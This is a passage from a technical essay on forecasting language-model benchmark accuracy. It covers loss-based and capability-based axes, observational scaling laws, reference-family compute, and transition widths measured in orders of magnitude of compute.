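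On MMLU, GSM8K and two other benchmarks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true one, and often much closer. In the best cases, the models used for the forecast were trained with a quarter of the compute needed to reach the threshold (0.6 OOM less). The method therefore gets some information from models that are uninformative on an ordinary accuracy plot. But like the definition above, it locates only the start of the transition, because the fitted line has no upper plateau.

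In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) predicted accuracy using a model ladder, a series of small models trained with the recipe planned for a large one. They predicted the loss on a benchmark's correct answers from parameters and tokens, then used an S-curve to predict accuracy from that loss. Their targets were a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion, and the ladder used about 1% of the targets' compute. The predictions were within 2 percentage points for both targets on four multiple-choice tasks, but the average error on four other tasks was 6.9 points.

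The ladder's errors show that the two steps can work well for a developer who controls the whole recipe, at least on some tasks. They don't show whether another family would follow the same S-curve. Downstream predictions are also generally less reliable than the best cases suggest. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) cite their own earlier work, in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably.

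All of these experiments used pretrained models, with at most some fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning can raise a model's accuracy without lowering its pretraining loss, so a loss axis would place a reasoning model and its base model at the same point.

### How training data change the second step

Within each of these experiments, all models were trained on the same or nearly the same text. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) varied the training text, tokenizer, architecture, model size, context length and optimiser settings in separate comparisons. They trained Llama-style transformers and Mamba models of up to about 420 million parameters from scratch. Mamba is a state-space model, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention. With public models such as Pythia added, the analysis covers more than 6,000 checkpoints.

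For each set-up they related a model's loss on general text, L_val, to its loss on the correct answers of benchmark questions, L_test. A shifted power law fitted well:

L_test ≈ K · (L_val − E_val)^κ + E_test.

E_val and E_test are the lowest losses the set-up could reach on each kind of text, and K and κ set the scale and bend of the curve. A change of recipe that only makes training more efficient moves models along this curve, but one that changes benchmark performance at a given loss moves them onto a different curve.

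Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the area between the fitted curves over a range of 2 bits per byte. Changing the training data produced areas of 0.17 to 0.22 relative to the other set-ups, while the areas among those other set-ups were 0.00 to 0.03. Dividing by the length of the range gives an average gap of about 0.1 bits per byte for data and at most 0.015 for the other changes. One exception was a group of public models whose curves deviated from those of models with the same data and architecture, perhaps because the public models use the same weights to read and predict tokens.

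Three Llama models, each with 417 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens, illustrate the effect of training data. One was trained on FineWeb-Edu, which is web text selected for educational value, another on C4, a more general web collection, and the third on a version of The Pile, a mixture of many sources, that excludes copyrighted material.

| Training text | Loss on its own kind of text | Average loss on five text collections | Loss on MMLU answers | Loss on HellaSwag answers | Average loss on five benchmarks |
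|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.58 | 2.24 | 3.02 | 4.04 |
| C4 | 3.17 | 3.58 | 5.33 | 2.95 | 4.78 |
| The Pile | 2.75 | 3.41 | 4.46 | 3.26 | 4.68 |

The FineWeb-Edu and C4 models have the same average loss on general text, but their average benchmark losses differ by 0.74. The gap is largest on MMLU and slightly reversed on HellaSwag. Comparing each model's loss on its own kind of text would be even worse, because it puts the Pile model first, although its average benchmark loss is much higher than the FineWeb-Edu model's. By contrast, a Mamba model trained on the same Pile text had the same average loss on general text as the Llama model (3.41) and almost the same benchmark loss (4.70).

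The models in the table were trained with only about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the measured outcome is loss on the answers, not accuracy. Models this small are far below the compute at which MMLU scores rise above chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show how large the data effect is, in percentage points of accuracy, at the scale of LLaMA or Qwen1.5. Its strength is that each comparison changes only one factor, which is rarely possible with public models.

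Lourie and colleagues adopt the finding as a working rule for experiments on model design. They treat models with equal loss as equally capable, provided the training data is the same. They checked the rule on two transformer designs that differ in whether the normalisation layers, which keep the signals inside a network at a stable size, come before or after each block of computation. Across models with 4 to 134 million parameters, the points for both designs fell on a common trend on several easy benchmarks, including the simpler ARC questions. The check is modest, since it covers two closely related architectures at small scale. They also state that changing the data breaks the correspondence, and they offer no substitute for comparing datasets.

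### When curves from different families coincide

According to these results, two families can share a curve on a loss axis only if they were trained on the same or very similar text, neither had extra training on the task, and both were given the benchmark questions in the same format. Their losses must also be measured on a common sample of text, in bits per byte if the tokenizers differ. Architecture, size and token count can then vary widely.

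Pythia, GPT-NeoX and the original Mamba models meet the first condition, since all of them were trained on The Pile. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that even removing duplicates from The Pile slightly changes the curve that models follow. The seven families listed at the start with their sizes and compute were each trained on different text, so no two of their curves should coincide exactly.

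If researchers pool such families anyway, differences in data flatten the curve on a loss axis just as efficiency offsets do on a compute axis. Suppose each family's transition is 0.20 nats wide and the midpoints vary by 0.10 nats between families, independently of loss. The earlier formula then gives a pooled fit to accuracy a width of √(0.20² + (2.56 × 0.10)²) = 0.32 nats. If families with lower losses were also trained on text that suits the benchmark better, the pooled curve becomes steeper instead. Fitting a separate midpoint for each family removes both distortions, but then the loss axis needs the same correction as the compute axis.

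### Converting a width in loss into compute

Estimating time or cost from a width in nats requires converting it into compute. Suppose several families share a curve whose 10% point is at a loss of 2.20 and whose 90% point is at 2.00, so each has a width of 0.20 nats. The number of OOMs of compute needed to cross that width depends on how each family lowers its loss. The table gives this number for four ways of scaling, calculated with the refitted Chinchilla formula.

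| How the family grows | Width in compute (OOMs) |
|---|---|
| 780 billion tokens for every size, as in PaLM | 1.5 |
| Best split between parameters and tokens at every budget | 1.8 |
| 300 billion tokens for every size, as in GPT-3 | 2.0 |
| 13 billion parameters throughout, with ever more tokens | 2.2 |

The family with 780 billion tokens has the narrowest transition because its small models are inefficient. At a loss of 2.20 it has more than 400 tokens per parameter, and by 2.00 it is close to the best ratio. The family with 300 billion tokens moves away from the best ratio and ends with about one token per parameter. A model fixed at 6.7 billion parameters would never complete the transition, since its parameter term alone keeps the loss at or slightly above 2.00. All four rows use the same constants. A recipe with its own values of A, B, a and b would change the widths, as would a different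 exponent like the one Gundlach and colleagues found for LSTMs.

For the best split, the conversion has a simple form. The part of the loss above E, the minimum that no amount of compute can remove, falls as a power of compute, with exponent c = ab / (a + b), which is 0.178 for the refitted constants. If L₁₀ and L₉₀ are the losses at the 10% and 90% points, then

width in OOMs = log₁₀[(L₁₀ − E) / (L₉₀ − E)] / c.

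The same drop in loss therefore requires more compute at lower losses. A drop from 2.2 to 2.1 takes 0.7 OOMs, whereas a drop from 2.0 to 1.9 takes 1.9 OOMs. Two benchmarks with equal transition widths in nats can have widths in OOMs that differ by more than a factor of two. Snell and colleagues predicted the thresholds to within 0.1 nats. If OpenLLaMA's loss followed this formula, that margin could correspond to roughly 0.7 to 1.9 OOMs.

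The formula is also sensitive to E. With c and the two losses fixed, lowering E by 0.05 reduces the width from 1.8 to 1.5 OOMs, and raising it by 0.05 increases the width to 2.2. A proper refit would also change the exponent, which might offset part of this effect. The original Chinchilla constants, which come from the same training runs as the refitted ones, have a lower E and a smaller exponent, and give a width of 1.4 OOMs for the same interval.

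Lourie and colleagues show how hard E is to estimate from small models. They fitted scaling laws to independent samples of 128 training runs at each of four sizes, from 4 to 34 million parameters. The laws agreed near the data, but their estimates of E varied greatly. This uncertainty affected the ranking of the two designs in the comparison of normalisation layers. Normalising after the block appeared to win at scales beyond the experiment when each design had its own E, but normalising before it stayed ahead when both shared one E.

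Poor tuning can distort the first step even without extrapolation. Lourie and colleagues found no scaling law when they tried only 4 combinations of settings such as learning rate at each model size, and they needed 256 for an accurate one. Small models were much more sensitive to these settings than large ones. If a developer tunes a family's small models badly, their losses are too high, so loss appears to fall faster with compute than it would with good tuning, and the converted width is too narrow.

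Even so, the conversion can help with families that have too few models on the transition. Loss keeps falling while accuracy is still at chance, so a family like Pythia can have a well-measured relation between compute and loss without any useful MMLU scores. If another family trained on the same text has models that cover the transition, its curve of accuracy against loss gives the width in nats, and Pythia's scaling law converts that to a width for Pythia in OOMs of compute. A family with a different recipe would need a separate conversion using its own scaling law.

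## Other benchmarks as the axis

Benchmark scores are easier to get than pretraining losses for public models, so Ruan and colleagues place each model on the horizontal axis by its results on other benchmarks. They call these fits observational scaling laws because the fits use existing models instead of newly trained ones. A better training recipe should raise a model's scores on these benchmarks as well as on the target task. If it raises both by corresponding amounts, families with different recipes will fall on one curve.

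### From eight scores to three capabilities

The data cover 77 base models from 21 families and eight benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval, HellaSwag, ARC, XWinograd, Winogrande (puzzles about what a pronoun refers to) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The first step condenses the eight scores by principal component analysis. This method subtracts each benchmark's average, then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, called the first principal component. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. The first component explains nearly 80% of the variation between models and the first three explain about 97%, so three numbers per model can replace the eight scores with little loss.

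Every benchmark has a positive weight in the first component, from 0.55 for GSM8K and 0.45 for MMLU down to 0.08 for TruthfulQA. Ruan and colleagues interpret this component as general capability. The second component contrasts mathematics and code with commonsense tests such as HellaSwag, and the third is mostly HumanEval.

The second step relates these capability scores to compute within each family. In the twelve families that Ruan and colleagues plot, a straight line in log compute explains at least 94% of the variation in the first component. The slopes differ greatly, with the component rising by 0.52 per OOM in Llama-2 and 0.13 in OPT. A rise of ten percentage points in all eight scores would therefore correspond to half an OOM of compute for Llama-2 and two OOMs for OPT.

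Part of this difference probably comes from the scale. The components are sums of accuracies, not logits, and the two benchmarks with the largest weights, GSM8K and MMLU, barely change with compute in weak models. Five older or weaker families (Pythia, BLOOM, GPT-Neo/J, OPT and XGLM) all have slopes between 0.13 and 0.17. A straight line can therefore fit well within each family even if the relation bends over the full range of capability.

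The third step predicts rescaled accuracy p on a target task from the three components S₁, S₂ and S₃:

logit(p) = P, with P = a + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃.

Each task has its own constants, which all families share, and compute doesn't appear in the formula. The fit minimises squared errors in accuracy.

### Predicting tasks once called emergent

Ruan and colleagues tested the method on four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent. For word unscrambling and questions in Persian, they fitted the law to the 47 models with no more compute than Llama-2-7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and predicted the performance of the other 30. For three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication, that split would have put many models with near-perfect scores in the training data, so they lowered the limit to a quarter of Llama-2-7B's compute. They also removed GSM8K from the axis for these two tasks.

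They had also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 to test them on future models. By September 2024 they had collected 20, including Llama-3.1-405B. The table compares the law with a single S-curve in raw training compute, using root mean squared errors in percentage points. The test errors appear to combine the held-out models with the later ones.

| Task | Training error, raw compute | Training error, capabilities | Test error, raw compute | Test error, capabilities |
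|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 1.6 | 1.1 | 11 | 6 |
| Persian questions | 1.6 | 1.3 | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 9.5 | 8.1 | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 7.9 | 5.3 | 35 | 10 |

The capability law has more free constants, so it should fit the training data at least slightly better than raw compute does. Its test errors are stronger evidence in its favor, at between about a quarter and just over half of those for raw compute. However, the raw-compute fit uses one curve for all families. A curve with a separate position for each family would be harder to beat wherever the training data include models from that family.

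Ruan and colleagues also fitted compute laws to single families, using Qwen1.5 on the two language tasks and OPT on the two arithmetic tasks. For each family, the laws extrapolated accurately on one task and poorly on the other.

The later models were harder to predict on some tasks. On GSM8K with ordinary prompting, the capability law's test error rose from 2.7 points on the held-out models alone to 5.1 once the later models were added, while the error for raw compute rose from 6.1 to 9.4. Ruan and colleagues also fitted the law separately to three newer tests, and its error was again lower than that of raw compute: 3 points versus 5 on GPQA, 5 versus 11 on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, and 4 versus 16 on BIG-Bench Hard. They had chosen benchmarks on which at least some open models already scored above a trivial level.

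In all of these tests, the evaluator must first run the new model on the axis benchmarks and then use the law to convert the results into a score on the target task, so none of the tests forecasts a score from compute alone. To predict what ten times more compute will achieve, a developer also needs the family's own line from compute to capability.

### Reference-family compute

A capability score has no natural unit, so Ruan and colleagues convert it into compute. They choose a reference family f and ask how much compute that family would need to match a given model. Within the reference family, P follows a line in log compute, which gives

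P = w_f · log₁₀ C + b_f.

Solving for compute gives every model, from any family, a reference-family compute C_f:

log₁₀ C_f = (P − b_f) / w_f.

Since logit(p) equals P, a plot of accuracy against log₁₀ C_f is a logistic curve with slope w_f. Its width is therefore

width = 2 ln 9 / w_f ≈ 4.39 / w_f.

The transition width depends on the reference family's slope. Changing the reference family rescales the axis by a constant factor and shifts it, but doesn't change any model's score or prediction error.

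Ruan and colleagues use Llama-2 as the reference, but their published formula and scores allow the same calculation for other families. For two-digit multiplication, the formula gives each model's P, and a least-squares line through a family's values gives w_f. With Llama-2 this reproduces their slope of 2.22.

| Reference family | Slope w_f (logits per OOM) | Width (OOMs) | Midpoint (FLOP) | Predicted accuracy, smallest to largest model |
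|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 | 2.37 | 1.9 | 5.1 × 10²² | 11% to 96% |
| Llama-2 | 2.22 | 2.0 | 1.0 × 10²³ | 43% to 88% |
| LLaMA | 1.69 | 2.6 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 30% to 75% |
| Pythia | 1.15 | 3.8 | 4.5 × 10²³ | 2% to 20% |
| BLOOM | 1.00 | 4.4 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 4% to 33% |
| OPT | 0.64 | 6.9 | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 2% to 10% |

The same scores and the same fitted law give transition widths from 1.9 to 6.9 OOMs. If compute quadruples every year, the narrowest transition takes about three years and the widest more than eleven. The longer widths are the least certain. OPT's largest model only just reaches a predicted 10%, so almost all of the family's 6.9 OOMs lie beyond any of its models. Qwen1.5 is the only family in the table whose models span nearly the whole transition.

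Llama-2 is an unreliable reference because it has only three models, which span 1 OOM. On two-digit multiplication, the 95% interval for its slope runs from −0.8 to 5.3 even if P is treated as exact, so the interval for the width has a lower limit of 0.8 OOM and no upper limit. With Qwen1.5 as the reference, the same calculation gives an interval of 1.6 to 2.1 OOMs.

Changing the reference can also change the relative widths of tasks. In Llama-2 compute, GSM8K with ordinary prompting has a width of 4.0 OOMs, twice that of two-digit multiplication. In OPT compute, the widths are 10.7 and 6.9 OOMs, a ratio of about 1.5. If a single component described capability, the ratio would be the same for every reference. With three components, the ratio can vary because each task weights them differently and each family improves on them at different rates.

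### Narrower or only less scattered

The four tasks can be compared on both axes once the raw-compute slopes are corrected. The plots label the raw-compute axis as a base-10 logarithm of compute in units of 10²¹ FLOP, but the axis extends to about 10, which would mean models trained with 10³¹ FLOP. The values make sense only as natural logarithms, so the widths in the table are computed after multiplying the raw-compute slopes by 2.303.

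| Task | Width in raw compute (OOMs) | Width in Llama-2 compute (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Persian questions | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 3.8 | 2.0 |

Three transitions look narrower in Llama-2 compute and one looks wider. For two-digit multiplication, however, changing the reference gives widths from 1.9 to 6.9 OOMs, and the raw width of 3.8 is well inside that range. With Pythia as the reference, the transition would look no narrower than on raw compute, and with OPT it would look much wider. The reduction in scatter is a firmer result because it doesn't depend on the reference.

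The narrow width for three-digit subtraction also relies on extrapolation. By the fitted law, Llama-2-7B scores about 80%, so most of the 0.8-OOM transition would occur in Llama-2 models smaller than any that Meta released. For Persian questions, most of the transition would occur in models larger than Llama-2-70B, which scores only 16% by the same law.

Good predictions don't guarantee stable widths, even with one reference. Ruan and colleagues fitted GSM8K with one to four components. With ordinary prompting, the width in Llama-2 compute is 2.9 OOMs with one component, 3.9 with two, 4.0 with three and 4.6 with four. Two and three components predict about equally well, and their widths nearly agree. But when Ruan and colleagues refitted the law to 12 models chosen to represent the whole collection, the width fell from 4.0 to 3.0 OOMs, although they judged that the smaller set kept overall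 prediction accuracy.

### Chain-of-thought prompting in different units

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, here by showing it eight worked examples. Measured in Llama-2 compute, it narrows the GSM8K transition from 4.0 to 2.2 OOMs. Ruan and colleagues also expressed the same chain-of-thought curve in the compute of other families. The table gives the compute three families would need to reach each accuracy, calculated from their fitted curves.

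| Family | 10% accuracy (FLOP) | 50% accuracy (FLOP) | 90% accuracy (FLOP) | Width (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 3.5 × 10²¹ | 5.6 × 10²³ | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.9 × 10²² | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 |
| Llama-2 | 4.3 × 10²² | 5.1 × 10²³ | 6.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 |

Ruan and colleagues conclude that Phi, trained largely on synthetic text, and DeepSeek-Coder, trained mainly on code, begin to benefit earlier than families with standard recipes but improve less steeply. Phi stays ahead of Llama-2 throughout the transition, while DeepSeek-Coder is ahead only at the start and needs more than four times Llama-2's compute to reach 50%.

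All three rows use the same fitted relation between capability and accuracy, so the differences come entirely from how each family's other benchmark scores rise with compute. These differences support the view that training data affect the slope of a family's curve as well as its position. The slope for Phi is weak evidence, though, because it comes from only two models, phi-1.5 and phi-2. Phi-2 is about twice as large and was trained on more than nine times as many tokens, so the line between them also reflects a change in training. The 10% point is extrapolated to about 1/50 of phi-1.5's compute. Gemma, which also has two models, gives a width of 1.3 OOMs for the same curve.

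### Overlap, contamination and uneven families

If an axis benchmark closely resembles the target, a tight curve is unsurprising. In the extreme case, the target would be used to predict itself, which is as circular as fitting efficiency offsets to every model. Ruan and colleagues guarded against this by removing GSM8K from the axis when they predicted arithmetic, and by not using MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, as a target. But an axis with too little overlap can miss the relevant skill. When they predicted performance on transcribing words into phonetic symbols, their predictions didn't match the trend exactly, possibly because the axis benchmarks cover that skill poorly.

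The fitted weights show that the law relies on correlations between tests rather than on a plausible account of the skills a task needs. For three-digit subtraction, one percentage point on XWinograd, which tests whether a model can tell what pronouns refer to in several languages, counts as much as 16 points on MMLU. Such a weight can predict well as long as the correlation holds, but a new training recipe that improves multilingual reading without improving arithmetic would break that correlation.

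Contamination, the presence of benchmark questions in the training text, can move a model along the axis without improving it on the target. In the multiplication formula, ten extra points on HumanEval from contamination add 0.65 logits. This would move a model 0.29 OOM to the right in Llama-2 compute and raise a predicted accuracy of 50% to 66%. If contamination varies at random between models, it flattens the curve, as errors in compute estimates do. If it is worse among stronger models, it stretches the right-hand side of the axis and makes the transition look wider still. The successful predictions for later models suggest that contamination did not hide the relation, but Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions don't account for it.

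They also acknowledge that models within a family may vary in efficiency. This variation has little effect on predicted scores, because the third step uses each model's measured capabilities instead of its compute, but it does affect widths, because the reference family's line sets the unit for widths. Meta trained every Llama-2 model on two trillion tokens, so an order of magnitude of Llama-2 compute means ten times the parameters and the same amount of text.

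### Progress from one family to the next

A different objection, made in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), is that predicting from the compute of one family leaves out algorithmic advances between families and would therefore underestimate future scores. For example, a forecaster who reads a future model's accuracy off the Llama-2 curve at its expected compute is predicting the accuracy of a larger Llama-2 rather than that of a model with a better recipe.

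The objection is correct for that use, but it doesn't affect predictions for a model whose other scores are known, since those scores already reflect its recipe. Forecasters can also partly address the objection by extrapolating reference-family compute, which includes efficiency gains, instead of physical compute, although the rate of those gains is as uncertain here as it is for effective compute.

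Pimpale and colleagues compared several axes on 38 models and six benchmarks. They repeatedly fitted S-curves to earlier models and used them to predict the scores of later ones. They excluded the target benchmark when calculating the first principal component of benchmark scores. The root mean squared error was 6.8 percentage points for that component, 8.0 for ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, 10.2 for log compute and 14.6 for release date. Both capability measures again had smaller errors than compute, but the gap was narrower than in the four emergent tasks. This may be partly because Pimpale and colleagues first adjusted compute for each model's split between parameters and tokens, which removes some of the differences between families.

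For forecasts of the leading models, extrapolating a capability score (the first component) from release date and then predicting the benchmark from that score gave an error of 8.2 points. Extrapolating the score from compute instead gave 10.5, and predicting the benchmark directly from compute gave 11.9. Few models were leading at their release, so these differences are noisy.

### Models with undisclosed compute

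A capability axis can include models whose developers disclose no compute figures. Ruan and colleagues used such an axis to study AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of agent tasks in which a model has to take a series of actions. They fitted the law to weaker instruction-tuned models and predicted the performance of the strongest, holding out GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The test errors were 1.5 and 6 percentage points, respectively. Each test covered only one or two models, and when they held out a fifth of the models on AgentBench, the law somewhat underestimated the held-out models' performance.

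Such models add points to the curve of accuracy against capability, but only an open family can show how capability rises with compute. For AgentBench, the slope is 1.0 logit per OOM of compute in Llama-2-Chat, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-2, so the width is 4.4 OOMs. The midpoint is at 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 400 times the compute of the largest Llama-2 model. Neither figure is an estimate of the compute that OpenAI or Anthropic used or would need to use.

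The same limit applies to Mistral-7B, an open model with an unknown token count. In the multiplication formula, its scores are equivalent to 4.0 × 10²³ FLOP of Llama-2 compute but 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP of Qwen1.5 compute. Its actual training compute could be above or below both.

The axis also needs new benchmarks as models improve. In Ruan and colleagues' data, GPT-4 already scores 95% on HellaSwag and 86% on MMLU. Pimpale and colleagues note that the first component stops rising once all its benchmarks are saturated. Models would then bunch together at the right-hand end of the axis, and if scores on a target task kept improving, they would appear to jump. Arena ratings don't saturate this way, but they have meaning only relative to the other models rated.

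For closed models, time can replace compute as the unit. Pimpale and colleagues found that both the first component and the Arena rating of leading models rose almost linearly with release date. Suppose a benchmark's logit rises by 0.02 per rating point and leading models gain 100 points a year. The logit rises by 2 a year, so the transition takes 2.2 years. If the models' compute grows by 0.6 OOMs a year, the transition spans 1.3 OOMs of physical compute. A single family with a fixed recipe would need more, but outsiders can't calculate how much more without the developers' compute figures.
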